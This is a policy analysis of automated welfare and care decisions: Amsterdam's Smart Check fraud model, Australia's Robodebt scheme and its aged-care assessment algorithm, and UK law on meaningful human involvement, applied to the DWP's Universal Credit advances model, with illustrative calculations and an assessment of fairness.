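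None of these rules would have stopped an official from reclaiming €11,000 over an unpaid €100. They regulate the software and how closely people oversee it, but the demand for €11,000 came from a strict reading of benefits law that officials applied equally to people no model had selected. A better-informed reviewer would have helped only if the office had also let her reduce the demand in proportion to the mistake.

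### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam knew this history when it developed Smart Check, a model for applications for social assistance, the basic benefit for people without other income. The model would estimate which applications needed further investigation, and an employee of the city's enforcement department would then examine them. Other users of such models had been much less careful. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Rotterdam said it had never tested whether its model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and the French benefits agency CNAF confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

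The city limited the model to 15 data fields. It chose ones it considered non-sensitive, according to *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a post on the commentator's blog The Digital Speaker. The model was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each field, so staff can see what raised a score. The city also listed the model in the national algorithm register. *L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA* (Braun, Geiger and Guo, 2025) reports that for nearly two years the city took informal advice from Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had been shocked to hear of the plan.

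Before the pilot began, the city gave the Participatieraad, a council that represents the people most affected, enough information for its members to identify particular fields that could lead to discrimination. The developers then changed the model, according to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform. The UN human rights office recommends roughly this approach, and the benefits office had done nothing comparable for its risk model.

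Early versions still wrongly flagged migrants and men too often, and the team tried to correct this by reweighting the training data. In the standard form of this method, developers weight each past case so that the share of problem cases becomes the same in every group. The numbers in the table are invented.

| | Past cases | Cases with a problem | Weight of a problem case | Weight of a case without one |
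| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Migrants | 200 | 100 | 0.60 | 1.40 |
| Others | 800 | 200 | 1.20 | 0.93 |

Investigators found problems in 100 of the 200 migrants' cases (50%) and 200 of the 800 other cases (25%), or 30% overall. With these weights, the 100 problem cases count as 60 and the 200 count as 240, so the rate is 30% in both groups. The model can no longer learn from these data that migrants as a group have more problems.

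According to the blog, the correction did not last in the 2023 pilot on real applications, where the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often instead. One possible reason is that the weights balance the old cases, while new applicants may be a different mix of people. In the example, a problem case from the majority counts twice as much as one from a migrant, so the model learns more from the majority's habits and circumstances. Equal rates by migration background also don't guarantee equal rates for men and women.

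Others judged the model more favourably. The City of Amsterdam's register entry listed the bias analysis results for almost all the sensitive characteristics tested among the advantages of the new approach. The city's research platform describes the pilot's results as positive on the chosen measures. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, believed that promising early results had vindicated the team, according to the Pulitzer Center's copy of the investigation. These judgments may still be right, because a model can do well on an overall measure, or better than before on most characteristics, and still make more mistakes about women.

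The city council was responsible for the final decision. Its concerns were similar to those of the Participatieraad, which had objected to both bias and the use of applicants' personal data. Reweighting could at best have fixed the bias. The city discontinued Smart Check after the pilot.

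## Australia: Robodebt and the assessment of older people for home care

Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, took officials out of most of the process, whereas Dutch officials decided every claim that the risk model selected. From July 2015 to November 2019, the scheme's software calculated debts with a formula that gave wrong results for people whose income varied during the year. A Royal Commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, reported on the scheme in July 2023 and recommended a legal framework for automated decisions. Australia still had no such framework in November 2025, when the government began using another formula to set older people's home care funding and stopped assessors from changing the result.

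### A year's income divided by 26

Australian unemployment and student benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients report their earnings to Centrelink, the welfare agency, while employers report annual totals to the tax office. The Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, designed Robodebt to compare the two and recover overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by a financial regulator. In its automated form, the scheme worked roughly like this:

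1. The software looked for people whose income according to the tax office differed from what they had told Centrelink.
2. The department wrote to them and asked them to confirm or correct the figure online.
3. If someone didn't answer, or couldn't show what she had earned in each fortnight, the software spread the tax office's total evenly over the period of employment on record. This could be the whole year, even for someone who had worked for half of it.
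4. It then recalculated her benefit from the average and demanded the difference.

Suppose a woman earns A$1,600 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year, or A$20,800 in total. She then loses her job and claims benefit for the other 13, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging spreads her earnings across the whole year, as A$800 in each of 26 fortnights. Assume a simplified benefit of A$550 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 in that fortnight.

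| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual earnings | A$1,600 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$800 | A$800 |
| Benefit she received | None claimed | A$550 |
| Benefit due on her actual earnings | None claimed | A$550 |
| Benefit due on the average | None claimed | A$200 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | A$350 |

The software would send her a bill for 13 times A$350, or A$4,550, although she owes nothing.

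The same calculation would be right for someone who earned A$800 every fortnight while claiming and reported none of it. But people usually claim unemployment benefit because their income has stopped or become irregular. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who wrote a report on averaging for the Commission, explained on Austaxpolicy that students were especially likely to be misjudged because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. He found the method completely inconsistent with the social security policies governments had developed since the 1980s.

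### The checks that the department removed

The department had compared tax and welfare records for years before Robodebt. An official would look into a discrepancy and could ask the employer for records of each pay period to check whether the person had worked while claiming benefits. This was slow, and by automating it the department aimed to start as many cases in a week as it usually did in a year, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*.

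The department stopped asking employers for evidence and left recipients to find it. A person might need payslips from a café that had closed five years earlier, and if she couldn't get them, the department kept the averaged figure. The early letters did not give the number of the department's compliance helpline. In Telangana, too, a family had to disprove a match that the state had never shown to be correct.

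Robodebt reversed the burden of proof in Australian law, which requires the government to show that a welfare debt exists. Average income doesn't show what a person earned in a particular fortnight. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that averaging, as the department used it, did not produce accurate results or comply with the rules for calculating income. Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court, and the government conceded the case in November 2019. That month, it also announced that it would no longer raise debts solely on the basis of averaged income.

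### The people who received the notices

The department raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The government later refunded about A$750 million and agreed in 2025 to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted the Commissioner's conclusion that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and that it made many people feel like criminals and traumatised them "on the off-chance they might owe money". Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* records that the Commission heard from people who had received debts and from the mothers of young people who had died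 by suicide after receiving notices.

The formula was more likely to be wrong about these recipients because their income was irregular, and many had little money or energy to contest the result. But none of the usual lists of vulnerable groups includes people with irregular incomes. An auditor who compared Robodebt's errors by sex, age and ethnicity might have found some differences but missed the main one, which was between people with steady and irregular incomes.

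The Commission recommended that, before starting a compliance programme, Services Australia, the department's successor, identify circumstances that could limit a person's ability to respond. It also recommended that staff contact recipients before removing a marker of vulnerability from their files. Both recommendations would help people who struggle with letters and websites, but people without those difficulties would still have received false debts.

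### Which kinds of oversight would have exposed the error

The Commissioner found that the removal of human intervention was a key factor in the harm. Human review would not have been enough on its own, however, because staff who handled cases by hand in the scheme's initial pilot also used averages. An official told to divide by 26 would also get A$4,550. Review by an official would have protected the woman in the example only if the department had required evidence of fortnightly earnings before staff could raise a debt.

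Appeals repeatedly exposed the error. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which then reviewed welfare decisions, struck down debts that were based on averaging. The department did not appeal these decisions to the tribunal's higher level, and the tribunal did not publish its lower-level decisions, so the next person with the same kind of debt had no ruling to cite. Each successful appeal corrected only one debt, and the department kept using the formula.

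A human on the loop could have found the problem with little effort by taking a few hundred averaged debts, obtaining the payslips and recalculating each debt from them. The difference between the original and recalculated debts would have been obvious. Unlike the test for ethnic bias in the Dutch model, this check needs no sensitive data.

A legal review before launch should have been enough on its own. Lawyers in the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014 that averaging didn't fit the legislation, but the proposal that reached Cabinet left out their advice. In the report's preface, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints, the Commissioner writes that it is "remarkable how little interest" there seems to have been in whether the scheme was legal.

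Publishing the formula would have let outsiders see the mistake at once. Journalists and academics worked out what the department was doing anyway, and by the end of 2016 the scheme was under heavy public criticism, but it continued for almost three more years. So the people who found the fault also needed the power to stop the scheme, which neither the critics nor the tribunal members had.

### The recommended framework and its status

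Two of the Commission's recommendations deal with automated decisions. In recommendation 17.1, the Commission asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation in its services, according to *Automated decision-making*, a summary by the law firm Hall & Wilcox. Agencies would give people a clear path to review, explain in plain language how the process works, and open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts. In recommendation 17.2, the Commission proposed a body to monitor and audit automated decisions, including for fairness and bias, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

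IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes Raymond Sun, a lawyer who took the report's key message to be that "there should have been a human in the loop". Neither of the two recommendations, however, requires a person to make or approve any decision. They rely on outside experts, auditors and appeals. This seems a better choice for a scheme like Robodebt, because the fault was in a rule that applied to everyone. But a body with the power only to monitor and audit would still depend on ministers to act on what it found.

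The Australian Government accepted both recommendations and presented its response as part of an agenda to ensure that "humans are put back at the centre of human services". The Attorney-General's Department then consulted the public from 13 November 2024 to 15 January 2025. When it published a summary, *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025), in August 2025, it was still "considering" a framework. In July 2026 the government gave the Attorney-General the task of developing one (Pollock, 2026, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*).

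On 7 September Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill to enact both recommendations, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*. Private members' bills seldom become law in Australia without the government's support. Chaney's *ADM Policy Paper* argues that agencies will find it harder to automate more of their work if the public doesn't trust them to do it. In late October, more than three years after the Commission reported, the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the health department had not complied with either recommendation in its assessment of older people.

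### Rules that apply only to AI

Federal guidance on AI progressed faster. The government published voluntary AI Ethics Principles in November 2019, the same month it gave up income averaging. The accountability principle states that "human oversight of AI systems should be enabled", and the explanation of the fairness principle warns of unequal effects on vulnerable and underrepresented groups. According to the explanation of the contestability principle, vulnerable people should receive particular attention when someone challenges an AI system's outcome, and oversight should make appropriate use of human judgment when a decision significantly affects rights. This explanation comes closer than most national texts to connecting human oversight with the protection of vulnerable people, but a claimant can't enforce it.

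The Digital Transformation Agency's policy on the responsible use of AI in government has applied to most federal departments since September 2024. Departments must name officials who are accountable for AI and publish statements about how they use it. The second version, from December 2025, adds a register of AI uses and, for the riskier ones, an impact assessment that follows the ethics principles. The National AI Centre published its Guidance for AI Adoption in October 2025 for other organisations, mainly businesses. Its six practices include "understand impacts and plan accordingly" and "maintain human control". The guidance covers affected people under the first and oversight under the second, separating the two much as the Indian guidelines do.

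None of these would clearly have covered Robodebt. The federal policy uses the definition of AI from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Under that definition, an AI system infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. Dividing a number by 26, as Robodebt's software did, involves no such inference. The EU's AI Act has a similar definition, and its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. South Korea's act and India's guidelines are also about AI.

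The broader rules would have covered Robodebt better. Canada's Directive applies regardless of the technique used, and its exception for software that applies legislation would not have exempted the department, because averaging was not in the legislation. Article 22 of the GDPR would probably have applied to debts that the software calculated when the recipient did not answer the letter. Recommendation 17.1 avoids the problem by referring to automation rather than AI.

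The choice of definition still matters, because the department that now assesses older people insists that it uses no AI either.

### How the tool sets a person's home care funding

Support at Home, which began on 1 November 2025, is a national programme that pays for nursing, cleaning, personal care and other help so that older people can stay in their homes. Assessors decide how much a person gets using the Integrated Assessment Tool, a long digital questionnaire that uses algorithms. A senior official told a Senate hearing that assessing someone with complex needs can take up to three hours, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. About 24% of assessments take place by telephone.

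The assessor asks standard questions and adds clinical tests where they seem necessary, choosing from 11 validated instruments that cover areas such as memory, mobility and depression. The algorithm then applies rules in section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025 to place the person at one of eight funding levels, as The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks 'AI' v 'algorithm' rather than answer the question* explains. A separate algorithm sets the person's priority in the queue. Finally, an official called an assessment delegate makes the legal decision.

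The assessor can also write free-text notes, but the algorithm doesn't use them. For example, she might note that a man manages at home only because his daughter is staying with him, and that the daughter leaves next month. Unless one of the scored questions captures this, the note will affect his support plan but not the funding for it.

The department says it knows of no AI in these assessments and has no plans to use any. The national audit office's *Aged care single assessment system* partly supports this, describing the algorithm as "rules-based". If so, the federal AI policy probably doesn't apply to the algorithm, although it affects people who are often frail and can't easily wait for a correction.

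### What assessors and delegates may change

Assessors could override the tool during its trials. Officials told the Senate hearing that the government had decided to remove this power in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. The change took effect with the new programme. In October 2025 the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing prepared a message telling assessors not to use the override function to move someone to another level of ongoing home support, for example from level 3 to level 4. It later released the message under freedom of information law in *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026).

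| Result | Can staff depart from it? |
| --- | --- |
| Level of ongoing home support | No |
| Priority for home support | No |
| Short-term restorative or end-of-life support, transition care | Yes, they can recommend it |
| Residential care | Yes, if they don't also recommend ongoing home support |

An assessor who thinks the tool has underestimated someone's needs can therefore recommend a nursing home but not a higher level of help at home. The department presumably didn't intend to steer people towards nursing homes, but the Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home Program Senate Inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the tool, long waits and higher prices among the causes of the programme's failure to keep people at home.

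Julia Atkinson, an assistant secretary in the department, confirmed to the Senate hearing that the law doesn't permit a delegate to override the classification. Senator David Pocock asked what delegates were for, in that case. Atkinson replied that they were a check and balance, there to make sure the assessor had filled in the tool correctly.

Checking the inputs matters, since a wrong answer about whether someone can climb stairs may change her funding level. But the delegate's role is limited to finding errors in those inputs. A trained assessor may have spent three hours with the person and written down why the result is wrong, yet the delegate who signs the decision has no authority to act on that explanation. A human is formally involved in every case, but this isn't meaningful oversight of the funding level.

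### The data behind the formula

The department told assessors that it built the algorithm on data from over 22,000 assessments, collected in a three-month trial that began in April 2023. It hired Taylor Fry, an analytics consultancy, to review the data, and the review is among the released documents.

Taylor Fry expected the data to be a rich source for policy, but its opinion mainly concerned a system that would run alongside funding assessments in 2024–25 without directly setting the funding. The consultants considered it important that a human might still make the final decision. Their scope did not include whether the system would perform well enough to decide without one. They also thought it prudent to run such a system for a time without letting it affect funding.

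They also found gaps in the trial data. Assessors had used the depression scale and the two incontinence scales in under 3% of assessments, probably because few people met the criteria for them. Assessors also used the cognitive tests, including one designed for Indigenous Australians, very little in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them that the tests were important. If the data contained few good records of people with dementia, for instance, the designers had less basis for judging how much support such people need.

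The department told the Ombudsman that it had since used more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 to inform changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* also argues that each of the 11 instruments has its own error rate and that the errors compound when the tool combines them. They may, but errors in different directions can also cancel out. The article's more persuasive point is that no study has compared the tool's results with the services people later needed. Without such a study, neither the department nor its critics can say how accurate the tool is.

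### The case for consistency

The government argues that human discretion was also unfair. Greg Pugh, the official in charge of home support, told the hearing that under the old system people with similar clinical needs received vastly different outcomes depending on where they lived and who assessed them. About 20% to 25% of home care packages in 2024–25 were at level four, the highest, but the share reached 60% in some jurisdictions. Differences in people's health are unlikely to explain a gap that large. An assessor who is generous with one client also uses money that another client is waiting for.

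Pugh also cited A$4 billion in unspent funds as a sign that some people had received more than they needed. Garbutt-Young's *Minister backs aged-care automation likened to robodebt* describes a similar sum as wrongly allocated. Unspent funds are weaker evidence, because people can leave money unspent for other reasons, such as a shortage of local care workers.

A formula removes differences between assessors, but it repeats any mistake it makes for everyone in the same position, as income averaging did in Robodebt. The Australian Greens' *Labor's failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026) asserts that the tool consistently underestimates needs, including those of people with motor neurone disease. The party is a political opponent of the government, and its statement gives no figure for how often this happens.

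The department could keep assessments consistent without banning overrides. It could let delegates change a level if they gave written reasons, then compare how often they did so in each region. A region that overrode 40% of results would stand out if the rest averaged 5%. Many overrides for the same illness would suggest that the formula was wrong about that illness. The department lost this information by forbidding overrides, and its officials couldn't tell the Senate how many times delegates had challenged an outcome.

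### What a person can do about a wrong level

Someone who disagrees with their level can ask for an internal review. By the time of the hearing, the department had registered around 800 requests about decisions by assessment organisations since 1 November 2025. It had finalised 181 of them and changed the decision in 24 of those (13%). More than 1,000 people had asked for a review by the time of Garbutt-Young's report.

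Later figures look very different. By mid-2026, reviewers had affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132 (59%), according to Liao in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*. The two counts can't cover the same cases, because the count given at the hearing already included as many as 157 finalised reviews that left the decision unchanged. The department may have included withdrawn requests in only one count, or counted different types of decision. Neither figure is an error rate for the tool, since people who accept a low level, or are too ill to challenge it, are never counted.

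A person whose answers are all accurate, but whose level is still too low for her needs, also has little to gain from a review. The reviewer can correct a wrong answer in the questionnaire, but presumably must apply the same rules when recalculating the level.

### Attempts to restore the override

The Australian Human Rights Commission called for human oversight in April 2026, when it welcomed the Ombudsman's decision to investigate (*Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments*, 2026). On 2 July the Senate passed a bill to restore the override, with support from the Greens, the conservative opposition and Pocock. The bill also had to pass the House of Representatives, where the government has a majority. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, promised that the government would introduce its own mechanism instead (Egan, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human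 oversight of home care algorithm*, 2026). The government had also set aside A$18.1 million to review and refine the algorithm (The Medical Republic, *DoHDA to spend $18m on review of controversial assessment algorithm*).

The Ombudsman's investigation, published on 26 October, found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. Assessors still had no authority to replace the system's decisions. The department had released information about the classification algorithm only on 6 October, and it was not yet clear whether outside experts could reproduce a result from that information. The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when an outcome is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests. The investigation supports allowing such overrides, but it did not test whether the tool's results were correct, so it does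 not show how often delegates would need them.

In November a Senate committee also called for immediate legislation in an interim report, which Yesil (2026) summarises in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*. Yesil, a doctor who works on medical AI, rightly adds that an override would not fix the faults in the scoring. An override would also help least when an assessor who is rushed or working by telephone doesn't notice that the level is wrong.

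The department only "noted" the Ombudsman's recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. That route would work well if the formula is right about nearly everyone. But if the formula underestimates the needs of everyone with a particular illness, their cases would not be exceptional, and officials would have to change the rules in section 81-10 to help them. An independent review of how the tool sets levels and priorities should show whether the rules need to change. The government plans to publish the review in the first half of 2027.

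## The United Kingdom: "meaningful human involvement" and the screening of benefit claims

An Australian delegate signs every decision on home care funding but can't change the funding level. Under British data protection law, that signature would probably not count as meaningful human involvement. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* makes a person's rights after an automated decision depend on whether a human was meaningfully involved in making it. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the main working-age benefits, uses a machine learning model to screen requests for urgent payments, and defends it on the similar ground that a member of staff always makes the decision.

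### What the 2025 Act permits

After leaving the EU, the UK kept Article 22 of the GDPR, which prohibited most solely automated decisions with serious effects. On 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with four articles, 22A to 22D, which apply only to decisions made on or after that date. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox calls this a shift from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

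An organisation now has to establish whether a decision based on personal data is significant, meaning that it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. It also has to establish whether the decision is solely automated, meaning that "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". When judging whether a decision is solely automated, the organisation must consider how far it reached the decision by profiling.

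If both answers are yes, the organisation may go ahead, but it must give the person information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

Stricter limits apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation. The organisation needs either the person's explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a contract or law that makes the decision necessary or permits it. These limits depend on the data the system uses, not on the people it affects. Age, nationality, income and postcode do not count as sensitive data. A model that uses no health data could still make most of its mistakes about sick people, because their work and rent histories look unusual, and the ordinary rules would apply to it.

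The Act doesn't define "meaningful". Ministers can do so through regulations that describe cases in which human involvement does or does not count. Both Houses of Parliament must approve these regulations. Ministers could use this power to rule out a two-second approval or to declare that a brief check is enough. They can also add to the safeguards and decide which effects are significant.

Decisions by the intelligence services count as automated only if the process gives a human no "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. Parliament chose a different test for everyone else, so "meaningful" involvement presumably requires more than a chance to step in. The Act is less consistent about human review after an automated decision. When the police postpone the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, a human must be meaningfully involved in reconsidering the decision,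 but the ordinary right to "human intervention" does not require the intervention to be meaningful.

### The regulator's draft guidance

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, has tried to make the test more concrete. It consulted on draft guidance from 31 March to 29 May 2026, and Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment the ICO is watching*, a law firm's note, expected a final version later in the year and a statutory code of practice after that. Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* summarises what the draft requires of a reviewer. She must:

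- review the decision before it takes effect
- be able to change the outcome
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors relevant to the decision

She must do this for every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because they leave some people's cases unchecked. A supervisor who only watches overall results would therefore not provide meaningful human involvement in the individual decisions. The organisation should also keep records of how and when a human was involved.

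The summary doesn't mention how much time a reviewer has. In *Human rights in the loop* (2026), Tom Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, argues that a reviewer also needs real permission to disagree and the practical power to do so in the time available.

### Three reviewers

Imagine three council officials each receive a software recommendation to refuse someone a housing payment. The first accepts the recommendation within seconds. The second thinks for longer, but her screen shows only a risk score. The third asks for payslips, speaks to the claimant and decides for herself before the council acts.

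| Reviewer | What she lacks | Likely status of the decision | The Act's four safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approves in seconds | Any real assessment of the case | Solely automated | Apply |
| Sees only the score | The facts behind the score | Solely automated | Apply |
| Investigates afresh | Nothing essential | Human | Do not apply |

The ICO was already concerned about the first reviewer in 2019, when it warned that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its output (Data Protection Report, *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making*, 2019). Both conditions matter, because a careful reviewer will also agree nearly every time with a system that is nearly always right. The council would need notes or timings to show which kind of reviewer it has.

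The second reviewer may have plenty of time and full authority, but she has no other information to check the score against. Because everything she knows about the claimant comes from profiling, the Act's requirement to consider profiling weakens the council's case. The third reviewer meets the test, although under the draft guidance she should also understand how the software works.

It is reasonable that claimants whose cases are properly investigated have less need of the four safeguards. But claimants don't know which reviewer they had, and the council classifies its own decisions. If it wrongly treats the first reviewer's approvals as human decisions, it won't send claimants the information they need to object.

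The regulator has found this mistake among employers. It spoke to 30 of them about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were "likely relying on solely automated decisions", according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean*. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that many had described their tools as decision support. A sample of 30 employers can't establish how common the mistake is elsewhere, and recruitment differs from benefits work. But these employers were talking to their regulator, so they had every reason to get the classification right.

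### Whether the law rewards token review

The government considered the old rules too complex. According to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*, it wanted to remove obstacles to innovation while keeping safeguards against unfairness. The same piece adds that automation can make decisions faster and more consistent. Faster decisions can matter a great deal to someone waiting for money.

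Public Law Project, a legal charity, opposed the change in written evidence to Parliament. It objected that, except for decisions using sensitive data, the bill removed people's right not to have a computer make significant decisions about them without meaningful human involvement. It also thought the government was missing a chance to clarify the safeguards.

A related criticism is that the law rewards token human involvement, because an organisation that can point to a human avoids the four safeguards. In *Humanwashing* (2026), Wilson, Swana and colleagues use the term for descriptions of a "human in the loop" that reassure people without evidence that the human has any effect. They note that people may learn very little about a decision that a human supposedly helped make.

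The criticism is fair, but it was even stronger under Article 22, when an organisation could use a token reviewer to get around a ban. Now a token reviewer only lets it avoid four safeguards that it may be able to provide fairly cheaply, so some organisations may prefer to admit that they automate. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), guidance for London councils, explains that many decisions outside Article 22 still require human review and transparency under wider data protection law or public sector rules.

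The more serious loss is that the new articles let software refuse a claim before a human has looked at it, which Article 22 generally prevented. The claimant then has to ask for a human review. Someone who has no money for rent, or who struggles with official forms, may lose the payment before anyone looks at her case, or may never ask for a review.

### How the advances model works

Universal Credit is the benefit for working-age people who are out of work or on low incomes. New claimants who can't cover their bills until the first payment can ask for an advance of up to the amount of that payment. DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion.

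In a letter to Parliament, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (2025), DWP's most senior civil servant, Peter Schofield, cites an earlier audit finding of around 100,000 fraudulent claims for advances over 18 months, worth £100 million to £150 million. DWP began to use machine learning against such fraud in 2021–22, according to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*.

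DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record from December 2025, describes a model that learns from the outcomes of past requests for advances to estimate the probability that a new one is fraudulent. If the model rates the risk as high, a caseworker reviews the available information before any payment and approves or declines the request. The caseworker doesn't see the risk rating or know that the model sent the case. DWP also sends caseworkers some low-risk requests, so they can't assume that every request is suspicious. Claimants who are refused can ask again, and the refusal doesn't end their claim for Universal Credit.

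DWP says that there is "no automated decision making by the model". This is true of refusals, but DWP's fairness assessment refers to requests that are "approved automatically", so a human decides only the cases that the model or another fraud check flags. Canada handles visitor visas similarly, using software that can approve an applicant's eligibility but can't refuse the application.

The record omits the model's design, its training data and the number of requests it flags, on the grounds that disclosure could help fraudsters. It lists required training as "N/A". In its draft, the ICO expects training in a model's limits, but a caseworker who doesn't know that a model is involved can hardly have received it. However, she also has no score that she could misunderstand.

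### What the fairness analyses found

DWP's first findings became public only because Public Law Project requested them under freedom of information law. The 11-page analysis found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality but reported "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment", according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. Tech Monitor reported that the department had redacted how these characteristics affected the results. The Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, concluded that DWP had "not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning". DWP promised in reply to publish its analysis of bias, according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*.

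DWP published the figures in July 2025 in *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment covering April 2024 to March 2025. It compares how often the model flagged each group's requests and how often caseworkers refused the flagged requests. DWP counts a flag as correct if the caseworker refused the request. A ratio of 1 means that a group had the same rate as its comparison group.

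DWP doesn't say what share of flags are correct, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. It estimates fraud and error at no more than £60 million of the £0.8 billion, or 7.5%, and says the model finds fraud 2.9 times as effectively as a random sample. Multiplying these figures suggests that about 22% of flags are correct. The true share could be quite different, because this calculation uses the value of requests in place of their number and leaves out fraud that staff had already stopped. Still, it suggests that caseworkers may go on to pay most of the people flagged.

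The last column below converts the ratios into numbers of people, assuming that the model flags 100 of every 10,000 requests from each comparison group and that 20 of those flags are correct. This leaves 80 people whose requests a caseworker checks and then approves. The first two columns of figures are DWP's.

| Group | Comparison group | Likelihood of a flag | Likelihood that a flag is correct | Approved after a flag, per 10,000 requests (illustration) |
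| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 127 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 85 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 112 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 248 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 183 |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 | 33 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 79 |

The result for people aged 55 to 65 is the clearest failure. The model flagged them almost three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and its flags were little more than half as likely to be correct. For people aged 66 and over, the ratio was 49, but DWP rightly advises caution about this figure. This group made up only 0.1% of the data and can get Universal Credit only in unusual circumstances, such as through a younger partner.

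People who reported an illness were flagged much less often than others. On this evidence, the model doesn't single out sick claimants, though its flags on them are less likely to be correct. DWP warns that a reported illness is not the same as a disability in law.

DWP considers a result good if both ratios are above 1 or both are below it, which is a weak test. Couples pass it although flags on them are only a quarter as likely to be correct as flags on single people. People aged 16 to 24 also pass, because caseworkers refused a larger share of their flagged requests. Yet in the illustration, about 60% more young people than people aged 35 to 44 have a legitimate request held up. The test gives some indication of whether caseworkers' time is well spent, but it doesn't measure how many honest people in each group have to wait.

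The nationality result shows the difference between these two ideas of fairness. A flag on a foreign national was about as likely to be correct as one on a British national, so a caseworker would have no reason to treat the two flags differently. But among people with legitimate requests, foreign nationals were more than twice as likely as British nationals to be flagged. When rates of recorded fraud differ between groups, a model generally can't equalise both measures, so someone has to choose which matters more. DWP judged that the model needed retraining because of the nationality result.

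Both measures also rely on caseworkers deciding correctly. If caseworkers wrongly refuse foreign applicants who have trouble producing documents, DWP will count those refusals as correct flags, and the model may learn from them when DWP retrains it. The Dutch model learned from officials' decisions in a similar way. DWP could check for wrongful refusals by having a second caseworker decide a sample of refused requests without seeing the first decision.

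### What the analysis could not test

DWP said age was the only legally protected characteristic it could measure. Claimants can choose whether to answer questions about ethnicity, disability and other characteristics, and fewer than 70% of those with flagged requests gave usable answers. DWP left these characteristics out because the people who answer may differ from those who don't. That is sound statistical practice, but it means nobody can say whether the model treats Black claimants fairly. Amnesty International told the Public Accounts Committee that DWP may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination", according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*.

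The department also states that nationality is not a protected characteristic. This is hard to reconcile with section 9 of the Equality Act 2010, which includes nationality in its definition of race. The finding on foreign nationals may therefore matter more in law than the assessment implies.

The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), a public watchdog that protects the rights of EU and EFTA citizens living in the UK, reached a more favourable view after meeting DWP and seeing confidential information about the model. It reports in *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor and that these citizens face no increased risk of disadvantage. It took no further action.

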